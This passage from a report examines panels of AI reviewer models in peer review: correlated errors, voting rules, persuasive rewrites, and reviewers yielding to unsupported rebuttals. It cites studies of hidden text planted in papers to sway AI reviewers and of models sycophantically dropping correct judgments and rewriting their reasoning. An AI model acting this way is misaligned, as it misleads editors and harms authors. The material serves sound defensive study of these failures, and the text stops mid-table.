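Disagreement can reveal a persuaded reviewer only if the models on the panel fail independently. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a panel can agree on a wrong verdict. Panels also split over many sound papers, so a split vote is weak evidence that a reviewer was persuaded.

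### Averaging, unanimity and referral

Suppose three reviewer models each give a flawed paper 5 out of 10, and an editor accepts papers that score 6 or more. The authors then rewrite the paper to be more persuasive, and each reviewer swayed by the new version raises its score by two points. The table shows what happens under three rules. Under the referral rule, the editor follows the panel when its members agree and asks a human when they don't.

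| Scores after the rewrite | Average score | Unanimity | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 7, 5, 5 | Reject | Reject | Human decides |
| 7, 7, 5 | Accept | Reject | Human decides |
| 7, 7, 7 | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Averaging dilutes the effect of one persuaded reviewer, but two are enough to get this paper accepted. Unanimity blocks the paper as long as one reviewer resists. Referral catches the same cases but sends split votes to a human. This matters most for a sound paper with one unfair reviewer, which unanimity rejects but a human can still accept. None of these rules helps when the rewrite persuades all three reviewers.

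### The chance that every reviewer is fooled

Let p be the probability that one reviewer accepts a persuasively written unsound paper. If n reviewers err independently, they all accept it with probability pⁿ. The Oxford team raised the ratings of about 38% of rejected conference papers with a new abstract. A higher rating is not an acceptance, but if we use p = 0.38 for illustration, three independent reviewers would all accept the paper with probability 0.38³, or about 5%.

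Now suppose the reviewers have something in common, such as a weakness for confident claims of novelty. With probability c, this common cause decides all their verdicts at once, so the paper fools either everyone or no one. Otherwise they judge independently. The probability that the paper fools all of them is then

c·p + (1 − c)·pⁿ.

With c = 0.5 and three reviewers, this is about 22%, four times the figure for independent reviewers. Adding reviewers can't bring it below c·p, which is 19% here.

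Requiring every reviewer to accept also means rejecting more sound papers. If each reviewer accepts a sound paper with probability 0.8, three independent reviewers all accept it 51% of the time. The table extends the calculation to other rules, using the same c for sound and unsound papers.

| Outcome | Unsound, c = 0 | Unsound, c = 0.5 | Sound, c = 0 | Sound, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer accepts | 38% | 38% | 80% | 80% |
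| At least two of three accept | 32% | 35% | 90% | 85% |
| All three accept | 5% | 22% | 51% | 66% |
| The three disagree | 71% | 35% | 48% | 24% |

A majority vote accepts most sound papers but stops few unsound ones. Requiring unanimous approval stops most unsound papers if the reviewers are independent, but it also rejects about half of the sound ones.

Disagreement is a poor detector even when the reviewers are independent. It flags 71% of the unsound papers, but also 48% of the sound ones. If 10 papers in 100 are unsound and persuasively written, the editor would send about 50 papers to a human, about 43 of them sound. A common cause halves both rates, so the panel misses more unsound papers and its flags are no more reliable.

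A common cause can also raise the chance that all three reviewers wrongly reject a sound paper, from under 1% to about 10%. Because the reviewers agree, the referral rule would not send the paper to a human.

### A test of unanimous juries

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, measured both sides of this trade-off on database queries. Six language models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests, 492 in total. The same six models then served as judges, in every possible jury of one to six members. A jury accepted a query only if every member called it correct. To determine which queries were correct, the researchers ran each one on ten databases and compared its results with those of a human-written query.

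Single judges varied widely. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best juries of two or three still accepted almost every correct query and were slightly better at rejecting incorrect ones. Juries of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected more correct ones, since each extra judge adds another chance of rejection. Composition mattered as well as size, and juries with weaker models tended to do worse.

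Ullah and Serwadda recommend a small unanimous jury of strong models, with a human to check what it rejects. That is reasonable for database queries, where a wrong rejection wastes a few minutes, but wrongly rejecting a paper can delay its authors by months. The queries were also not written to persuade the judges, and the rates for incorrect queries are imprecise because five of the six models answered almost every request correctly, leaving few incorrect queries to judge.

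### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the main large study of shared errors, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

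Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An editor who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get a less independent panel than expected.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated employers who each use a randomly chosen model to shortlist the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen at random, almost everyone would have got one. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% isn't a rate of unfair exclusion. Still, a sound paper could face the same problem if every journal used similar reviewer models, since resubmitting it elsewhere would bring much the same verdict.

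The correlation between two reviewers' errors can serve as c in the formula above, but the 60% figure can't, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often they fail together. In the common-cause model, both reviewers are fooled with probability c·p + (1 − c)·p². If their errors were independent, this probability would be p², which is lower by c·p(1 − p). Dividing that difference by p(1 − p), the variance of a single reviewer's errors, shows that the correlation equals c.

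In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With c = 0.39, three reviewers in the running example would all accept the unsound paper 18% of the time.

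All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case, while the common-cause formula predicts about 125. A shared weakness probably sways most of a panel more often than all of it, so the formula is only a rough guide for large panels.

Averaging also helps less when reviewers' errors are correlated. If the errors of any two reviewers have correlation ρ, n reviewers reduce random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones would. By this formula, Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from independent models of the same quality. On two further datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

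Newer models seem to make more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In the running example, this correlation would raise the chance that all three accept the unsound paper to 24%.

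Using models from different companies made little difference in that study. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models. Mixing strong models with small, older ones made the errors more independent, since those of the two groups correlated at only 0.07. But the small models were also less accurate. Although a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

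None of these studies asked models to review papers, and the mistakes they counted were not caused by persuasion. Persuasion could make errors more correlated, because an author can test several drafts on several models and submit the one that persuades them all.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a paper is sound

When several reviewers agree, an editor naturally gains confidence in the verdict. The mathematics of averaging seems to support this. Jiang and colleagues, whose panel accepted so many fabricated papers, had proved that adding reviewers makes the panel's decision more reliable. For M independent reviewers who score papers from a to b, the probability of a wrong decision is at most

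exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ)),

where σ² is the random variance of one reviewer's score and γ is the distance between the panel's expected score and the cut-off for acceptance. The bound shrinks exponentially as M grows.

But "wrong" here means different from the decision the panel would reach on average, whether or not that average decision is correct. If persuasive writing has lifted the panel's expected score above the cut-off, adding reviewers makes the mistaken acceptance more likely.

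Persuasion can make a panel more consistent. Suppose three reviewers give a flawed paper 4, 6 and 7, but all give it 7 after a persuasive rewrite. The editor no longer sees the disagreement that would have signalled a problem. Similarly, in the Oxford team's experiment, repeated reviews by the same model agreed more closely after some of the abstracts had been rewritten.

The best argument for using a panel is that models don't all respond to framing in the same way, and rewrites that sway one model often fail with another. In the formula, c is therefore well below 1, so a varied panel should catch some persuasive papers that one reviewer would miss.

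Differences between models help less when a rewrite sways most of the panel. Hossain and colleagues call this vulnerable-subgroup failure. They found that when errors are concentrated in part of a panel, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse. An editor who monitored only that average would think the panel had become more independent, even though its verdicts had become less reliable.

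Their remedy is to rank decisions by how many supporters they have outside the vulnerable group. When many judges share the same errors, the remedy is instead to give less credit to agreement between judges who tend to err together. To tell which problem the panel has, an editor needs some cases with known answers, such as research papers with planted flaws and persuasive rewrites. The gains from replacing a majority vote may be small, though. When Hossain and colleagues applied their method for choosing a voting rule to eight outside datasets, it selected a plain majority vote every time. Kohli found that established alternatives to a majority vote recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

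### Does disagreement reveal errors?

A short literature search found no study that measured how well disagreement within a panel detects persuasively rewritten papers, or how often it flags sound ones. Kohli's results allow a rough test of how well it detects ordinary errors. The nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 290 of those. The counts in the table below are calculated from Kohli's figures, treating every split vote as a flag.

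| | Majority wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagreed (flag) | 251 | 430 |
| Models agreed (no flag) | 29 | 290 |
| Share flagged | 90% | 60% |

Disagreement within the panel does help identify errors, since the majority was right on 91% of items when the panel was unanimous and 63% when it split. But catching 90% of the errors meant sending two thirds of all items to a human, and most of those didn't need correction. Kohli had deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a panel might split less often on clearer cases. With nine members, a single dissenter is also likely, so an editor could require at least three before referring a paper to a human. That would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

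Another benchmark has a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong. But it is hard to tell which dissenting model is right, and the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a wrong majority can look convincing next to a single model that is right.

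False-alarm rates may also differ between fields. In a small pilot reported in *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) found that one group of reviewer models had false-positive rates about 40 percentage points apart on two collections of programming problems. The cause is unclear, since flawed reference solutions or prompts that suited one collection better could explain the gap. Even so, an editor should measure how often a panel splits over sound papers in the journal's field before treating a split as a warning.

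A proper test would need sound and unsound papers, each in a plain and a persuasive version. If the panel disagrees no more often about persuasive versions of unsound papers than about plain versions of sound ones, its disagreement reflects ordinary differences of opinion.

### Separate verdicts or a debate

Members of a panel can judge separately, or read each other's views and revise their own. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared both arrangements against single judges. The judges compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, seeing each pair once in each order. The table shows how often the two verdicts conflicted. The answers in the hard set all came from one model and so were closer in quality.

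| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, best member | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Three strong models, combined | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Three weaker models, best member | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Three weaker models, combined | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 4B in debate | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 30B in debate | 26.1% | 51.8% |

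Combining separate verdicts made judges slightly more consistent. Debate made them much less consistent in three of four comparisons, and helped only the larger Qwen model on the hard set. Changing the number of rounds, the roles or the order of speaking didn't fix this loss of consistency.

This isn't a clean comparison, because the panels combined three different models while each debate used one model in several roles. It also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a panel that always fell for the same framing would score perfectly. In the same study, having a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair took less compute than a panel and reduced conflicting verdicts by 16%, more than either panel did.

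An editor who wants to use disagreement to detect a persuaded reviewer should record each reviewer's verdict before any discussion begins. Once reviewers have read each other's reasons, agreement may only mean that one of them gave in, as lenient judges tended to do when paired with strict ones.

### When reviewers repeat a criticism

Editors also look for agreement on particular criticisms. If two reviewers independently notice the same missing control, the complaint seems more credible. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both rely on similar models.

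In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper make the same criticism. A language model split each review into separate criticisms and matched them across reviews. Overlap between two reviews is the number of shared criticisms divided by the number in the review that makes fewer. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers made about as many criticisms as before, but a third review added 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12.

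Language models probably account for part of this. Across those two years, two reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by a language model overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and the detector can't distinguish a review that a model wrote from one that it only edited.

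These reviews came from a conference's reviewers, not a model panel, and Gusev did not check whether the repeated criticisms were true. Reviewers might overlap more because better tools help them find the same real flaws, or because they are repeating the same mistaken objection. The second possibility could hurt sound papers, because area chairs may give more weight to repeated criticisms, even wrong ones, as at NeurIPS 2021.

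An editor can't solve this by counting only repeated criticisms, because that would discard many valid objections. At an overlap of 21%, about four fifths of the problems in the shorter of two reviews have no match in the other. Counting every criticism would include the false alarms that each additional reviewer adds. Zubeldia and colleagues found that, on error-free machine-learning papers, between 11.5% and 22.7% of the criticisms from three single models with detailed instructions were false.

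### An aggregator that doesn't see the paper

If the model that combines several reviews into one recommendation also reads the paper, the authors' framing can influence it directly. An editor could instead give this aggregator only the reviews. The paper could then affect the recommendation only through what the reviewers wrote.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) provide limited evidence. They tested several review systems on 50 rejected papers, before and after adding hidden text aimed at AI reviewers. One system, AI Reviewer, passes its reviews to an aggregator that doesn't receive the hidden text. The score that another model inferred from the system's reviews rose by 0.72 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.42 points for a simpler system without an aggregator.

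Teo and colleagues suggest the aggregator as one possible reason for the smaller increase. They also point out that AI Reviewer's form has a section on limitations, which the planted text didn't target. The increase for their own system was only 0.70 points without an aggregator, partly because the system noticed the planted text in 8 of the 50 papers. The score that AI Reviewer itself gave rose by 1.32 points, so its recommendation was hardly protected. The finding also may not apply to persuasion, because a favourable description of a paper's results can easily survive into a review even if a planted command doesn't.

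If a paper persuades every reviewer, all the reviews are favourable and no disagreement reveals the problem. If one reviewer resists, the aggregator can detect the disagreement but can't check which side is right. It may favour the more confidently written review, and would then be swayed by persuasive writing just as the other reviewers were.

The editor could reduce this risk by giving the aggregator the passages, tables and calculations that each reviewer cites, without the abstract or discussion. The aggregator could then check a disputed point against the evidence while seeing little of the authors' framing. If the cited evidence doesn't settle the dispute, the aggregator could refer the paper to a human, who would have a specific disagreement to resolve and wouldn't need to read every paper with a split vote.

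## Can a reviewer be kept from yielding to an unsupported rebuttal?

When an author sends a rebuttal, the reviewer model has already given a score and a list of criticisms. It has to weigh that judgment against the author's objection, and language models can err here in two opposite ways.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that models became more confident in an answer once they had chosen it, and resisted changing it. Yet they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted their answer than to advice that supported it. A reviewer model might therefore defend a false criticism because it had already made it, or drop a correct one because the author objected.

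Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In a simple rebuttal set-up, the model receives the author's reply as a user message, so it may try to accommodate the author.

### What a confident reply does to the score

Wang and colleagues tested whether an unsupported rebuttal raises a reviewer's scores, using the same 100 ICLR 2025 papers as in their experiments on prestige and wording. After Gemini 2.5 or GPT 5.1 had reviewed a paper, the researchers sent the model a computer-generated reply that confidently contested the criticisms but offered no new evidence. The model then scored the paper again. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores rose by an average of 0.42 points for Gemini 2.5 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.48) and 0.65 for GPT 5.1 (0.58 to 0.71). For both models, that is about twice the gain from saying that the paper came from a world-leading laboratory.

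Wang and colleagues report that 81% of papers got a higher score after the reply and none got a lower one. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that scores rose in 89% of cases across both models, without giving a separate figure for each model. The averages are therefore a better basis for comparing the two models, and they show that GPT 5.1 yielded more.

After an unsupported rebuttal, scores rose about as much for the best papers as for rejected ones. An editor could correct for this by raising the cut-off for acceptance only if every author sent such a rebuttal. Some authors would concede a valid point instead, which would put them at a disadvantage.

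The experiment used only one style of reply, so it can't show what made the reply persuasive. It also included no valid rebuttals, so it can't distinguish a model that adds half a point after any reply from one that adds half a point for a bluff and two points for good evidence. Finally, the researchers didn't ask the models to score the papers again without a reply. Random variation can't explain the result, since it would have lowered some scores, but a request to reconsider might raise scores by itself.

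Rebuttals that cite something can also cause problems. In *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reviewed 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers in several roles, each with its own priorities. A model playing the author then wrote a rebuttal, which had to cite the reviewers' claims or the literature and could promise revisions such as further experiments. The table compares the decisions of three of these reviewers, before and after the rebuttal, with the conference's decisions.

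| Reviewer's priority | Rejected papers it accepted: before | After | Accepted papers it rejected: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 31.6% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Clear exposition | 11.2% | 50.2% | 51.3% | 23.7% |
| Experiments | 12.9% | 51.5% | 54.6% | 26.5% |

These percentages are calculated from the published results. Sahu and colleagues call the underlying figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but the figures match the reported accuracy only if they are read as the shares of papers classified correctly.

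The rebuttal led the reviewers to reverse their rejections of many papers that the conference had accepted, but it also led them to accept many more that the conference had rejected. The reviewer concerned with exposition accepted about 28% of the sample before the rebuttal and 62% after it, whereas the conference had accepted 45%. All three reviewers' decisions matched the conference's less well after the rebuttal.

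Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy. The reviewers may also have given credit for promised experiments that nobody had run. The conference's decisions are an imperfect reference, because the people who made them could read the real authors' replies.

### The same argument as a reply and side by side

If an objection is persuasive partly because it comes as a reply, the same objection should be less persuasive in another format. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and various academic subjects. The study sampled 300 questions from each of five datasets and gave them to eight models: DeepSeek V3, four GPT models of different sizes, and three Llama models.

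Each model answered the questions and explained its reasoning. The researchers then picked cases in which another model had reached a different answer, so that the original answer was right about half the time. In one condition, a user replied with the other model's full reasoning and asked for a final answer. In the other, the original model acted as a judge, seeing the question and both answers together and choosing between them. The table gives averages over the eight models, partly calculated from each model's results.

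| How often the model chose the rival answer | As a reply | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 56% | 44% |
| Its original answer was right | 45% | 31% |
| Its original answer was wrong | 66% | 56% |

The side-by-side format reduced mistaken concessions by 14 percentage points, but it also reduced justified ones by about 11. A reviewer using this format would therefore be less likely to withdraw a false criticism of a sound paper.

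The effect varied widely by model. Llama 3.3 70B adopted the rival answer 86% of the time when it came as a reply and 57% of the time when the answers appeared side by side. GPT-4.1 did so 36% and 27% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o mini instead adopted the rival answer more often side by side (46%) than as a reply (38%). An editor would need to test their model before relying on the side-by-side format.

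Some of the advantage may come from reasoning before answering rather than from the format. The judge had instructions to analyse both lines of reasoning before it chose, whereas the model that received a reply had to return only a letter. That model might also have done better with time to reason.

The wording of the reply also mattered. Models gave up a correct answer 76% of the time when the user flatly stated, without giving a reason, that the rival answer was right, but 16% of the time when the researchers presented the same bare answer formally, as something to assess. The flat statement is the closest match to an unsupported rebuttal. But the side-by-side condition always included full reasoning, so we can't tell from it how a judge would treat a reply that gives no reasons.

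These results allow a rough estimate of when a reviewer should listen to replies at all. Let q be the share of disputed criticisms that are correct, a the probability that the reviewer drops a correct criticism, and b the probability that it drops a false one. Compared with ignoring every reply, the share of disputes that the reviewer gets right changes by

(1 − q)·b − q·a.

In the experiment, half of the disputed criticisms were correct (q = 0.5), and listening to the objection raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points when it came as a reply and 12 when it was shown side by side with the criticism. If 80% were correct, listening would lower accuracy by 23 points in a conversation and 14 side by side. Listening helps only if b/a, the rate of dropping wrong criticisms divided by the rate of dropping correct ones, is greater than q/(1 − q), which is 4 when q = 0.8. The models' ratio was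 about 1.5 in conversation and 1.8 side by side.

Real authors know their papers and may supply better evidence than a rival model, which would raise b. Newer models may also do better. Still, the calculation suggests that changing the format is not enough on its own. The reviewer also needs a rule that makes false criticisms much easier to overturn than correct ones.

### A fresh reviewer and a named reason

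Kim and Khashabi advise people who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session. An editor could adapt this to peer review and add a requirement for evidence:

1. The original reviewer lists its criticisms separately and records how much each one lowered the score.
2. A fresh reviewer, which could be the same model in a new session, receives one criticism, the reply to it and the paper's methods and results. It doesn't know who wrote either statement or which came first.
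3. The fresh reviewer names the passage, data, calculation or argument that answers the criticism, or reports that there is none. A second check confirms the evidence.
4. The editor restores the points for that criticism only if the evidence passes the check.

The fresh reviewer has no earlier answer to defend and no user to please. The editor should run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two statements, and refer the dispute to a human if the verdict changes. Hiding authorship takes some work, because phrases such as "we thank the reviewer" reveal who wrote a statement. Another model could restate both sides in the same plain form, but it might drop a detail that the dispute depends on.

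In the invented reading-app trial, reading speed rose more among pupils who used the app. The reviewer objects that the people who timed the pupils may have known which ones had used it. It gives the paper 5 out of 10 and records that the score would be 7 without this objection. The table shows what would follow from three possible replies.

| Author's reply | Evidence named | Result of the check | Score |
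|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has misunderstood the design, which any expert would recognise as rigorous | None | Nothing to check | 5 |
| The timers worked from recordings labelled only with pupil numbers | A paragraph in the supplement | The paragraph confirms it | 7 |
| The timers did not know, although the paper omits this | None yet | The editor asks for the testing protocol | 5 until the protocol arrives |

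The empty reply earns no points because the fresh reviewer has no evidence to cite. In an ordinary conversation, it might have earned half a point or more. The valid reply earns the full two points, however modestly the author words it. The third reply may well be true, so the editor shouldn't treat it as a bluff, but nobody can verify its new information until the authors send a document.

The rule could still protect a false criticism. Suppose the reviewer wrongly claims that the trial had no comparison group, and the author replies, without citing a passage, that it did. An unsupported reply is no reason to raise a score, but the criticism may still be false, so the fresh reviewer should search the paper for the answer instead of judging only what the author cites.

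Reviewers need to treat arguments as carefully as data. An author may correctly point out that a criticism misreads a statistical test, without adding results. If the rule accepted only new data or quotations, it would penalise this author for doing the analysis properly the first time. The fresh reviewer could instead write out the argument in steps that someone else can check.

This procedure works least well for criticisms of a paper's importance, because there may be no passage or calculation that would settle them. The editor could leave those criticisms to a human.

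### What has been tested on papers

No published study seems to have tested the full procedure on research papers. The closest test is Rebuttal Bench, one of several benchmarks in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). A model reads criticisms and replies based on public reviews from ICLR, *Nature Communications* and *eLife*, then decides whether each reply resolves the criticism. In the hardest version, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 out of 100 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 43.5.

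These scores suggest judging a rebuttal is difficult even as a separate task, but they aren't typical error rates. An AI agent built the benchmark under human guidance, and the researchers chose the version that passed their quality checks and on which Muse Spark scored lowest. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on a version built with less guidance. Each version has only ten tasks. The benchmark doesn't compare a fresh reviewer with one that has already committed to a score, so it can't show whether the procedure reduces yielding.

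*DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a system with a similar evidence rule. A model playing the author challenges each criticism and has to find support in the paper, and the reviewer model can reply, for up to three rounds. This could filter out unfounded criticisms before a human author sees them. But the two models argue in turns, and Kim and Khashabi's models conceded most in that arrangement.

Wang and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which they have not tested. The system would record how the score changes during the exchange and alert a human if it drifts too far. The record would be useful, but a limit on drift could easily flag the wrong cases. In their experiment, the empty reply added about half a point on average, while a reply that exposes a serious mistake in the review ought to add much more. A limit low enough to catch the empty reply would also flag most successful valid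 rebuttals, so the editor would also need to know why the score changed.

A reviewer's explanation may not reveal that it yielded to an unsupported rebuttal. Kim and Khashabi noticed in their records that models seldom apologised when they gave in, and instead distorted or discarded their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. The editor should therefore keep a copy of the original criticism and its reasons outside the conversation. Training a model not to yield is a separate approach that could be combined with this one.

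### How often should a score change?

Human reviewers sometimes change their scores after a rebuttal, though usually they don't. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared scores before and after the rebuttal period at two conferences.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores compared | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Unchanged | 81% | 75% |
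| Raised | 17% | 23% |
| Lowered | 1% | 1% |

Some of the unchanged scores belong to reviews that the authors never answered. In 2025, authors joined the discussion of 73% of reviews, and about 30% of those ended with a higher score.

*From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) reports a similar rate in 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a natural language processing conference, where 29.7% of overall scores rose or fell after the rebuttal. Most of these changes were only half a point, but about two thirds of the half-point changes crossed a boundary between recommendations, so even a small concession to an unsupported rebuttal could affect whether a paper is accepted.

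Human reviewers and the models can have similar average score changes but behave differently. At ICLR 2025, the average human score rose by 0.37 points, from 4.78 to 5.15, which is close to the 0.42 that Gemini 2.5 added for an empty reply. But three quarters of the human scores stayed the same, and the scores that rose went up by an average of 1.7 points, whereas the models changed most scores slightly. Part of this difference comes from the rating scale, since ICLR reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 and couldn't make small adjustments. Even so, a reviewer that responds to evidence should leave most scores unchanged after empty replies and make substantial changes after good ones.

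The rate at which human reviewers change their scores after a rebuttal is a rough comparison and shouldn't serve as a target. Kargaran and colleagues found that replies with evidence were more likely than vague defences to precede a score increase, but the strongest predictors of a change were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Human reviewers may partly be moving their scores towards their colleagues', which isn't a reason to think better of the paper.

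A reviewer model that never changed its score would pass the test by Wang and colleagues perfectly. It would also make rebuttals pointless, because authors could not get a false criticism withdrawn. The earlier calculation partly supports ignoring replies when most disputed criticisms are correct. But if 20 of 100 disputed criticisms are false, ignoring every reply leaves all 20 in place and harms authors who have done nothing wrong. A test of any defense should therefore report both how often the reviewer withdraws false criticisms after valid replies and how often it withdraws correct ones after empty replies.

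*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful design for such a test. In an experiment on human reviewers, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested whether reviewers cling to their original scores. They randomly divided 108 researchers into two groups and compared one group's revised scores with those of a control group that had nothing to revise. They designed the experiment so that the two sets of scores should match if nobody clung to an earlier score, and found no significant difference.

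One group of reviewer models could review a paper, receive a valid reply and revise its scores, while a control group would have the reply's evidence from the start. If the revised scores stayed below the control group's, the models would be too stubborn. For an unsupported reply, the control group would review only the original paper, and revised scores above the control group's would show that the models had given in to pressure.

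## Can training make a reviewer robust over several turns?

The defenses so far change what a reviewer model reads, what it has to record, or who checks its verdict. Training instead adjusts the model's weights. The goal is a reviewer that keeps a correct judgment under pressure and gives up a wrong one when the author offers a good reason.

Training probably causes much of the yielding. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had gone through the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The base models seldom dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely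 held ones.

### Why rewarding firmness is not enough

When an author disputes a criticism, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer keeps the criticism | Reviewer withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism is correct | Firmness: the flaw still counts | Yielding: a flawed paper gains |
| Criticism is false | Stubbornness: a sound paper stays marked down | Correction: the sound paper recovers |

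*Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out that earlier studies of yielding mostly counted how often models abandoned correct answers. Training only on cases where the model starts out correct rewards stubbornness as much as careful judgment. Suppose a model sees 100 correct criticisms, each followed by a reply that contains no valid argument, and earns a point whenever it keeps the criticism. A model that weighs every reply carefully can earn 100 points, but so can one that never changes its mind. If the training adds 100 false criticisms with valid replies, and a point for each criticism the model then drops, the careful model can earn all 200 points, while a model that never yields or always yields earns only 100.

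In an experiment reported in *Resist and Update* (2026), a model trained only to resist pressure did become stubborn. It resisted every time, even when the pressure came in three kinds of wording that the training hadn't included, but it accepted only 1% of the corrections it should have accepted.

Current commercial models differ in a similar way. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a more credible source made the suggestion and a change was warranted, Opus 5 revised its answer 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%. An editor who chose Opus 5 because it resists persuasion by authors might therefore get a reviewer that also ignores valid rebuttals.

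Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, warn that a single rate of changed answers combines cases where a model gives in with cases where it corrects a mistake. They replayed conversations with eleven leading models about 760,000 times. Under pushback, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The models that gave in most to a flat contradiction were not reliably the ones that gave in most to a challenge that named no alternative, so a test needs both kinds of pushback.

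Studies disagree on whether an empty challenge can help. In *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges made models drop correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* reports that such a challenge can prompt a model to correct itself if the model is allowed to reason before it answers. A reviewer that must reply with only a score may therefore perform worse than the same model allowed to reason about the challenge first.

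### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, introduced a method that rewards both firmness and correction. They called it Persuasion-Balanced Training and generated its data from arguments between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The two models answer a trivia question separately. If the second model saw the first one's answer, it would usually adopt it, and there would be nothing to argue about.
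2. The models take turns as persuader and listener. At each turn, the persuader writes alternative messages that appeal to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and the listener writes an accepting reply and a resisting one. Each alternative starts a new branch, so the conversation grows into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.
3. A program scores every message. A message earns one point if its answer is correct, plus the scores of all the direct replies to it.
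4. The program compares alternative replies to the same message. Another model checks that they really give different answers, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply.

In symbols, the score of a message m is

s(m) = correct(m) + Σ s(r),

where correct(m) is 1 or 0 and the sum covers the direct replies r.

Suppose a model has the right answer and its opponent objects. A reply that resists scores one point, plus two more if the opponent adopts the right answer in two of its possible next replies, for a total of 3. A reply that gives in scores 0, and the branch ends because both models agree on a wrong answer. Resisting is therefore the preferred reply in this training pair. In other pairs, the model starts with a wrong answer and the preferred reply accepts the correction.

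Pairs that favoured resisting were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds. They first trained a model to imitate the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they trained some models only on pairs that favoured resisting and others only on pairs that favoured accepting.

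The main test used new trivia conversations. In half of them, the model had given a correct answer and its opponent argued for a wrong one. In the other half, the model had given a wrong answer and its opponent argued for the correct one. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model ended with the correct answer.

| Model and training | Started right | Started wrong | Overall |
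|---|---|---|---|
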